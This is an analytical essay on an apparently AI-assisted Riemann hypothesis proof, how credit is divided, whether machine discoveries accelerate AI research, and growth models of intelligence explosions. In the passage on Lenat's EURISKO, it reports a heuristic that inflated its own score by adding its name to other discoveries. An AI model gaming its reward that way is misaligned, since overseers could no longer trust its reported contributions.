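In the note he published with the proof, which Zvi quotes, Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might bear on it. He chose the direction, combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the real situation that resembled it. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

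Alpöge's main example of Claude's contribution starts from Sergei Stepanov's work in the late 1960s, which gave a new way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis about counting points on curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point to be counted. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes m times at every point, there can be at most d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over, so Alpöge and Claude looked at imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then proposed using a chain of √X links for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge thought this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

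MeteoWeb credits Claude with the chain, while Alpöge credits it only with the chain's length. This small difference shows how easily a machine's share of the credit can grow when others report a discovery.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part, and compared him and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". But nearly all the evidence about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude and announced the proof the week the company went public. On the other hand, few mathematicians would want to play down their own part in such a famous proof.

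Two attempts by Claude come close to an experiment on how much human direction matters. In late July, according to Live Science, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried more than 600 lines of attack, with little human help beyond encouragement. It failed, but produced the bound on the zeros as a by-product. An internal version of Claude succeeded between 6 October and 16 November, with the number theorist Alpöge choosing the direction. That suggests Alpöge mattered a good deal, but the model may have been better by then. Alpöge's timeline also begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about Stepanov determinants, which nobody could have used in July.

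RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted this kind of confusion. It argued that researchers would pass ideas back and forth with AI models until nobody could say how much credit belonged to the machine. It also predicted disputes over whether a machine's results were interesting. The Riemann proof avoids that second problem because mathematicians had agreed that the question was important long before a machine answered it.

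The Navier–Stokes case is less clear. When OpenAI released its proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival one, and critics accused the company of bullying them, as Understanding AI recounts. The two men announced a stronger result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) mentions that they used several AI models for an earlier result on a related equation, following a general approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. OpenAI's agents may have got there first, but that is weak evidence about what people could do, since a rival team was already close and its own result depended on both people and machines.

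Accounts of a discovery may also leave out contributors. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right about how much it already knew, the discovery might fail even the first and weakest test.

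### How far people can follow the proof

Alpöge did not fully understand his own proof when he released it, and said he would do his best to understand and explain it. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called releasing it in that state "frankly completely outrageous". A proof checker could not help with understanding the proof, because it only verifies that a proof is correct.

The length of the original code was the first obstacle. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 23 years to read it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a compact version of about 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in under six weeks. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original. The rest consisted of tools for that argument, including whole theories that Mathlib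 lacked. Outside volunteers could remove only about 8% by deleting unused code, so Sernau and Claude had to restructure the proof and, in places, find different arguments. Claude wrote all the new code, while people supplied direction and advice.

Someone could read all of those 76,000 lines without understanding the proof, but mathematicians soon understood its main ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible to a very high degree but cannot be very large, and these two constraints together give the bound. This resembles Stepanov's polynomial, with divisibility in place of repeated zeros. Rubinstein's fuller account, written with help from three AI systems, runs to 265 pages and still has gaps. Two other write-ups exceed 1,100 pages each, but AI did much of the writing, and no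 independent person has reviewed either in full.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, about a weighted sum over primes evaluated only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). If the sum's growth stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must hold, because any zero in the wrong place would push the sum above that limit. Holtz proves this implication but leaves the much harder proof, that the sum does stay below the limit, to the Lean code.

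In early December people could follow the plan of the proof but not its hardest part, and Maynard said that no human yet understood it fully. The third meaning of "beyond human capacity" therefore applied, though only two weeks had passed. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until 2006 to work through it, but they did not conclude that it was beyond human capacity, since a human had written it.

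### Whether people would have reached it anyway

The proof surprised almost everyone who had predicted when it would come. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected it around 2035, and as recently as July their forecast had been in the 2040s. (Zvi notes that many users don't update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.) Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05%.

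These numbers measure surprise, but they are little evidence of what people could have done alone, because they concern when a proof would arrive by any means, and Tao's date assumed help from AI. The 167 years of failure are also weaker evidence than they seem. Howlett notes that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the problem because they considered it a waste of time.

One mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, who works independently in Rome, spent nearly 12 years on a proof without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he began in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, under Conrad, with a target broader than the generalised hypothesis that Alpöge claims. Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months, and the two planned about another year of work. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft appeared on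 the blog of Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society. Conrad explained that silence would have let people conclude that human creativity now requires AI.

The draft is not a proof. On page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. He said the paper was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". After about eight hours Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had spotted with the help of AI models, and he declined to say whether the strategy was sound. Conrad, who knows the manuscript best, called it credible and without major gaps, but he is Masullo's former supervisor and spoke before other experts had had time to study it.

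If Masullo's approach works, people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided, perhaps within a year or two of the machine. The fourth meaning of "beyond human capacity" would then be false for this problem, and the machine's advantage would be mostly speed, at six weeks compared with well over a decade. If the approach fails, that would not show that everyone else would have failed too.

It will be hard to learn much more about what people could have done alone, because anyone who proves the hypothesis from now on will know that a proof exists and can look at the machine's ideas. Masullo's draft is valuable partly because it shows how far one person got without that knowledge. Repairs to the draft will be harder to interpret, since AI has already helped to find its faults.

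Something similar happened after the August result on zeros. Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that more than two-fifths of them lie on the line, and over the next three decades people added only about one percentage point, which might have looked like a human limit. Within weeks of Claude's paper, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed its result by a different and more intuitive route, and went further. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) also cites an October paper that raises the figure to 67.35%. Lamzouri showed that the mathematics was within a person's reach once someone had shown the way, but not that people would have found it unaided, since he was building on what Claude had found.

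### Earlier machines

Machines passed some of these tests long ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ (the four-colour theorem). They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. No person could have done that checking in a reasonable time, and many mathematicians objected to a proof they could not check themselves. So the second meaning applied to the proof, and the third arguably applied to the computer's part. This did not lead to runaway progress, because the program's checking had no bearing on how to build a better computer, and people devised the proof's strategy.

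A famous move in the board game Go looked more like invention. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that some commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, and it won the game. That estimate described what players usually do, which is a poor guide to what they can do. Three days after that game, Lee won the fourth with the help of a move that the program had rated just as unlikely.

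AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself, so a stronger version gave the next one better games to learn from. This feedback loop made AlphaGo better at Go but not at designing Go programs, which DeepMind's researchers continued to do.

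## How a discovery can lead to better AI

The Riemann proof has no obvious direct use in AI, because training a model doesn't involve locating zeros of the zeta function. Even a programmer whose method relied on the hypothesis would gain little, since, as Understanding AI notes, mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true.

In general, a discovery can improve AI in three ways:

1. Developers use the result itself, such as a faster algorithm for something that training does constantly.
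2. The result shows that some way of training or directing AI works, and developers apply it to AI research.
3. The result brings in money, chips or electricity, and developers use them to train and run more AI.

In each case it matters how large the gain is, how long it takes to arrive and whether it can happen again. The gain should be measured by how much it reduces the total cost of producing a better model, and that reduction is usually far smaller than the headline figure. The delay adds to generation time, and a gain that happens only once can't sustain an explosion.

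### Using the result directly

Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven but requires more additions. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

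In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for more shortcuts of this kind by playing a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple array and corresponds to one multiplication, so reducing the board to zeros in fewer moves gives a method with fewer multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues reported in *Nature* that AlphaTensor cleared the 4×4 board in 47 moves, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which models don't use. AlphaTensor was more useful when its designers scored methods by their speed on a particular chip. Some of the methods it found this way multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual ones.

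*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts AlphaTensor, a specialised network, with its 2025 successor AlphaEvolve, which uses a general language model. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A model, such as Google's Gemini, alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. The user typically has to supply the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs.

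AlphaEvolve's benefits to AI came from more mundane work. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel (a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip) by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reports that a better way of scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel by finding a better way to cut large matrices into tiles that suit the chip, not by finding a new multiplication method like the one with 48 steps.

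A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saves only 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

The delay was short. Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, reported that it cut kernel tuning from months of engineering to days. How often such gains can recur is less clear. A kernel that already runs close to the chip's limit can't be sped up much, but new chips and new model designs need new kernels. A summary on daily.dev of DeepMind's 2026 update lists many further successes, including doubling the training speed of a model at the payments company Klarna. Google saved only 1%, probably because it had already tuned its code better than Klarna had. All these figures come from DeepMind or its customers, and a saving of 1% adds very little to growth unless many more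 follow.

### Why a better exponent need not speed up training

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, which it credits to an internal model, about how the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. The textbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n×n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. With Strassen's method, doubling n multiplies the work by only seven, for an exponent of about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest exponent that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

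Progress on ω had become very slow. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an attempt in August 2026 in which AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program that took about five hours per run on one chip. The record before October was 2.371177, which improved on the previous record in the fourth decimal place. OpenAI's proof lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8.

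*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent version that works in every number system where division is possible, with a Lean formalisation. The argument starts from multiplying polynomials. The paper defines a number that measures how much matrix multiplication someone can extract from a given computation. For two polynomials with *a* coefficients each, this number is at least *a*^(4/3). It is at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω), because multiplying the polynomials takes essentially 2*a* − 1 multiplications. As *a* grows, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4. One of the paper's inequalities, applied to an object that Strassen studied in 1987, already gives a bound of about 2.321, better than every earlier record.

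None of this produces a faster program. Xie (2026) points out in *What the Machine Invented* that OpenAI's proof constructs no algorithm and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026) constructed an algorithm within weeks in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

These constants matter because an exponent describes only how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices. Suppose the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps for matrices with n rows and columns, and the textbook method takes n³. When n is 16,384, a realistic size for a large model, n³ is about 1,450 times n^2.25, so the textbook method takes fewer steps if C is above 1,450. If C were a million, the new method would take fewer steps only when n exceeded 100 million. One matrix of that size would hold ten million billion numbers, far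 more than any current model contains.

Even Strassen's method, which has a small constant factor, rarely helps. *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* (Weinstein, 2026) argues that fast methods still can't easily beat conventional ones in everyday computation. The fast methods use fewer multiplications but need more additions and move more numbers through memory, and AI chips have circuits designed for the textbook method.

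The exponent also might not fall any further. On 24 November OpenAI released a second paper claiming that 9/4 is the exact limit. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that faster multiplication would allow an impossible degree of compression in networks that check lists for repeated entries. The Lean version of the proof covers only circuits without division, and the full claim still lacks independent confirmation. In *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Kasanmascheff reports an incompatible claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2.

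If it is OpenAI, nobody can repeat October's gain. The claimed minimum of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions would still leave room for improvement at particular matrix sizes. For 4×4 matrices, that minimum would be 12, while AlphaEvolve's method uses 48.

### An invention that is itself an AI improvement

Some machine inventions improve AI training, at least on a small scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic calls Claude's result superhuman, which is a fair description of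 the pace, but the company gives no figure for what a person could reach in a month.

Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the result as a 52-fold speedup in real training, because the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A real speedup of that size would cut a three-month run to under two days. The two numbers are also separate scores on the same exercise, and the second model did not begin where the first had stopped. In 2025, AlphaEvolve did similar work on code that Google's engineers had already tuned, and saved 1%.

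The exercise also leaves out much of AI research. Someone else has chosen the goal and the measure of success. Faster code produces the same small model sooner, whereas much software progress comes from methods that produce a better model. And a large-scale training run uses thousands of chips that must exchange data and sometimes fail, so a trick that works on a small model may not work at that scale.

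Still, Claude's improvement on a fixed task is evidence that it has become better at one part of AI research, which no theorem in number theory could show.

### Whether the method carries over

Yudkowsky claims that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to AI research, even if no one uses the theorem. In the post Zvi quotes, he adds that for three decades people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it hard to dismiss the hypothesis as a famous problem that happened to be easy for machines.

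He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process may enrich it further.

The point about advance warning is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, which was reasonable when AI had solved only less celebrated problems. The claim that the methods carry over is less certain, because a number theorist chose the direction and it isn't clear how well the methods would work without a comparable expert.

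Kai Williams raises the opposite possibility in Understanding AI, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. That would be reassuring about many jobs, but much less so about AI research, much of which is coding. Williams also notes that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable. His view is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than it looks, and they differ on how much of AI research resembles a problem whose solution a proof checker can verify.

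### Which parts of AI research have a good check

Because Lean sorts correct proofs from faulty ones so cheaply, a developer can train a model on thousands of attempts and reward only the correct ones. AI research has some checks nearly as good and others that are far worse. The times below are rough:

| Part of AI research | Check | Time for one check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing faster kernels | Compare the outputs and time the run | Seconds to minutes | Unusual inputs, other chips |
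| Improving a training method on a small model | Train the model and test it | Hours to days | Whether the gain survives on a large model |
| Designing a full-scale training run | Carry out the run | Weeks to months | What another design would have achieved |
| Making a model more useful | Benchmarks, then experience with users | Days to months | Skill at the test without skill at the job |
| Choosing which problem to work on | Wait and see | Months to years | What the neglected problems would have yielded |

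Kernels are the strongest case for Yudkowsky, but even there people do much of the work. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a kernel-writing contest in which people set the objective, the tests and the rules for accepting a change, and AI agents searched within them. When the agents stopped improving, people switched between GPT and Claude models or had agents debate one another. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions, so a definite test may exist only because people have already done much of the thinking.

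An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how a check on small models can mislead. Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

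There is hardly any check on judgement about what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour, and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong, a model judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

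Anthropic replies that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is the best support for Yudkowsky's claim, since it suggests that the testable parts make up most of the work. But finding out what breaks at full scale still takes a full-scale run, so even a model that is excellent at fixing things has to wait for the results.

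Yudkowsky is probably right about kernels and small experiments, where developers can build thousands of scored tasks within months and reuse them on each new model. The inference weakens as checks become slower.

### Money, chips and energy

A discovery unrelated to AI can still fund AI development. Suppose an AI laboratory spends $50 billion a year on compute, and a drug that its model discovered earns $1 billion a year in profit. That profit could buy the laboratory 2% more compute. The drug would first need years of clinical trials, so the money would arrive several generations of AI later.

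The Riemann proof might earn its $1 million prize, enough to repeat Anthropic's $18,000 experiment about 55 times. The publicity could be worth far more to the company, but its effect would be hard to separate from everything else that attracts investors and customers.

Discoveries about hardware can improve AI more directly. AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a circuit in Google's AI chips, and VentureBeat reported that the chip designers had validated it and that it was going into an upcoming design. The gain will come only after factories make the chips and Google installs them. A discovery about batteries or power stations would usually take even longer to improve AI.

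If a discovery brings in the same extra income every year, that income buys a steady extra amount of compute, which isn't feedback. Feedback requires the extra compute to produce AI whose next discovery earns more or arrives sooner. Chip supply can also be a limit. If factories are already working at capacity, a richer laboratory may only outbid its rivals for chips, without increasing the world's total compute. Feedback loops that expand the chip industry are a separate matter.

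### AM and EURISKO

The hardest thing to judge in advance is whether a source of discoveries will keep producing them. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran into this problem with his program AM (1976). AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and around 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as looking at extreme cases. It altered its concepts to make new ones, tried them on examples, and spent more time on those its heuristics rated interesting.

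AM started without the concept of number and arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, primes, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This was remarkable, although people had known all of it for centuries and AM proved none of it. AM then ran out of good ideas. Lenat concluded that heuristics suited to sets were poor guides to number theory, and AM had no way to make new heuristics.

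EURISKO, which Lenat developed over the following years, treated heuristics as concepts too, so some heuristics could rewrite others, a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and won, then won again in 1982 under changed rules. But he had reviewed the program's results each morning and steered it away from bad ideas, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. The scoring was also easy to exploit. One heuristic raised its own value by adding its name to the list of creators of other successful discoveries.

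EURISKO stalled as well. Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language built around list operations that are closely related to elementary mathematics. A small random change to a short program therefore often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. As the concepts became more complicated, the programs grew longer, and most changes produced nonsense.

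Heuristics were harder to change usefully, because each took much more code than a simple concept. EURISKO made progress with them only after Lenat devised a language that split each one into many small parts, so that changing one part again gave something sensible. Much of the programs' apparent inventiveness therefore came from a notation that a person had chosen, and a new subject could require a new notation. Chalmers's proportionality thesis failed here, since better heuristics did not bring a proportionate ability to find better heuristics.

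AlphaEvolve is less vulnerable to this problem. Its changes come from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human code, so they often make sense even in a long program. Someone still has to supply the evaluator. Sensible changes can also become scarce, as they do when a kernel approaches the limits of its chip.

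## The mathematics of self-sustaining improvement

AM and EURISKO each made a series of discoveries and then stopped making new ones. Whether AI research would stall in the same way depends on how much each improvement adds to the research effort and how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put both into one equation, partly to explain why economic growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers kept growing. Most recent theory of intelligence explosions adapts his equation to AI.

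### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and L for the research labour that goes into improving it. A then grows at the rate

g = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

where g might be 10% a month and θ is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent λ measures how well extra labour helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. At 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers progress about 29% more slowly.

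While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. A fixed team would make slower and slower progress, so laboratories have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time A doubles, the chips can run twice as many copies, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L, and letting θ absorb the number of chips, gives

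g = θ × A^λ × A^(−β) = θ × A^(λ−β)

The extra researchers push g up and the harder ideas push it down. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, tells us which effect wins:

- If r is above 1, g rises as A rises. Each improvement brings the next one sooner, which is an intelligence explosion.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A doubles at regular intervals. This is exponential growth.
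- If r is below 1, g falls as A rises. A never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Chan and colleagues state the same condition as λ > β. They also point out that "efficiency" can mean two things. If models become cheaper to run, a laboratory gets proportionally more automated researchers, as the equation assumes. If models become cheaper to train, it gets more capable researchers, and it is much less clear how many ordinary researchers each one is worth.

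### Ten doublings

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a time T. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| λ | r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.54T | 7.5T | Twice the starting rate |
| 0.5 | 1 | T | 10T | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.87T | 13.9T | Half the starting rate |

When λ is 0.6, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%, so each takes about 93% as long as the one before. If T is six months, the ten doublings take less than four years, compared with seven years when λ is 0.4.

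The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. The first three doublings take a total of 2.8T, 3T and 3.2T in the three cases respectively, and nobody can measure software efficiency accurately enough to be confident of differences that small.

r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, r would still be 1.2, but ten doublings would take only 6.3T because the gap between λ and β would be wider.

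### What one discovery does to the rate

If a machine finds an improvement that raises A by 1%, roughly the size of AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini's training, the growth rate changes by a factor of 1.01^(λ−β). Progress becomes about 0.1% faster if λ is 0.6 and about 0.1% slower if λ is 0.4. It slows in the second case because the discovery leaves fewer ideas to find and the extra copies don't make up for the loss.

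In the equation, the growth rate depends on the current value of A, not on how A reached it, so a sudden gain moves the laboratory further along the same curve. If efficiency doubles every six months, a 1% gain puts the laboratory less than three days ahead. A discovery that doubled efficiency overnight would put it six months ahead, an enormous commercial advantage, but progress would then continue just as it would have six months later. Whether the growth rate keeps rising depends only on the returns to research.

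An invention could matter much more if it changed the exponents. A method that stopped thousands of AI researchers from duplicating one another's work would raise λ and might lift r from just below 1 to just above it. A discovery could also be evidence that AI can now do the research, which is what makes L depend on A. Either would be a good reason to expect faster progress.

### The comparison with a chain reaction

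The returns to research are one version of what Yudkowsky called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in his 2013 report. We can use r to make his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction more exact.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. A chain reaction that starts with 100,000 splittings will, after 10,000 generations, have about five if k is 0.999 and more than two billion if k is 1.001. A small difference near a threshold can therefore have a large effect, and r has the same kind of threshold.

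If k stays at 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. AI researchers who multiplied like that would give the r = 1 case, in which progress sustains itself but doesn't speed up. The comparison fits r better if doublings take the place of neutrons. For progress to speed up, one doubling of research effort has to produce more than one doubling of efficiency, which then supplies more than one doubling of research effort.

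A reactor also differs in that its k depends on the uranium and the control rods, and one more neutron hardly affects it. In AI research, each discovery changes both the number of researchers and the difficulty of what is left to find, so r could drift as research continues.

### Estimating r from the past

Nobody has to wait for automated research to estimate r. Suppose human research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates for years. The growth rate g can stay constant only if extra labour exactly offsets the harder ideas, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

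r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

In other words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this idea in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their estimate of how fast software improves gives most weight to language models. The compute needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. The cost of running a model of a given standard had halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain some of that fall. They chose a figure between the two, six months, as the doubling time for efficiency.

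For r itself they relied largely on the research group Epoch AI, which had compared efficiency gains with growth in research effort in several fields. They added a rough estimate of their own for algorithms in general:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data a system needs to learn by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
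| Satisfiability solvers (programs that search for values meeting logical conditions) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about it. They consider image recognition the most relevant of the six, but its figure ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

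They then adjusted the estimates. Improvements made after training, and methods that let models think faster, might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures largely leave out, might plausibly double it again. These adjustments gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when compute was growing quickly, which may have caused some of the measured progress, so they cut the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

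These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the effect they are meant to detect. The final range runs from half to twice the threshold. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is at least decently likely under these conditions. That is a fair reading of their range, but slightly different adjustments could make it just as fair to call an explosion unlikely.

An r above 1 is not enough to cause an explosion without automated research. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware, yet chips improved exponentially for decades without an explosion. People were designing the chips, and making chips faster didn't increase the number of designers.

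Even if r is below 1, automated research could improve software quickly. Eth and Davidson imagine that software efficiency doubles in one month when full automation arrives. For simplicity, they ignore duplicated work by setting λ to 1. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

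### Growth towards a vertical line

When r is above 1, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite by a particular date. In the example with λ at 0.6, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them fits into about 15T. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, which it never crosses. Hardly anyone thinks efficiency would literally become infinite. The equation must stop describing the world before then.

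Another reason to distrust the equation at high speeds is that it would allow ten years of progress in five minutes if L were large enough. No number of researchers could do that, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some ideas depend on earlier ones.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) examined the conditions for growth to approach a vertical asymptote. (He uses r for 1 + λ − β, so his values differ from the ones here, but they pass 1 at the same point.) He found that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. This happens, for example, if doubling times shrink by a smaller proportion each time, so that the second doubling takes about half as long as the first, the third about a third as long as the first, and so on. If the first doubling takes time T, the total time is T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which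 grows without limit as the series continues. Efficiency eventually outgrows any exponential curve, but it does not become infinite by any date.

This happens if A grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Ord suggests that it could do so because each researcher might become slightly more productive as the research community grows and there are more colleagues to learn from. He admits that this is a narrow case, which duplicated work or harder ideas could easily rule out.

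His more important result concerns generation time, the time one round of the feedback takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if researchers could use every small gain immediately. In practice, a laboratory trains a new model, puts it to work and uses what it finds to train another. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth cannot have an asymptote at any finite date, however large the improvements become.

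An asymptote therefore requires each round of improvement to be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. Chalmers's speed explosion meets this condition because each round takes half as long as the one before. The improvements must also add up to more than any fixed limit, which is possible even if they get smaller, as long as they shrink slowly enough.

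Ord illustrates the point with two extreme cases, and starting each at A = 1 shows how odd the result is:

- In one, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. There is no asymptote, because these times add up to more than any limit. But after four rounds, or just over two years, A is a number with about 620 digits.
- In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. There is an asymptote, but it is about 100 years away, and after 50 years A has reached only about 70.

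An asymptote is therefore a poor test of whether progress is dangerously fast. Ord similarly points out that if AI made everything happen ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

The result is more useful for deciding what to watch. People often quote doubling times, which combine how much each round achieves with how long it takes. If rounds always take three months but achieve more and more, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Progress would still be speeding up, so a floor on generation time rules out the asymptote but not an intelligence explosion.

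Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that a round of improvement can take. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving the main training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so they soon stop producing gains unless the slower ones also advance.

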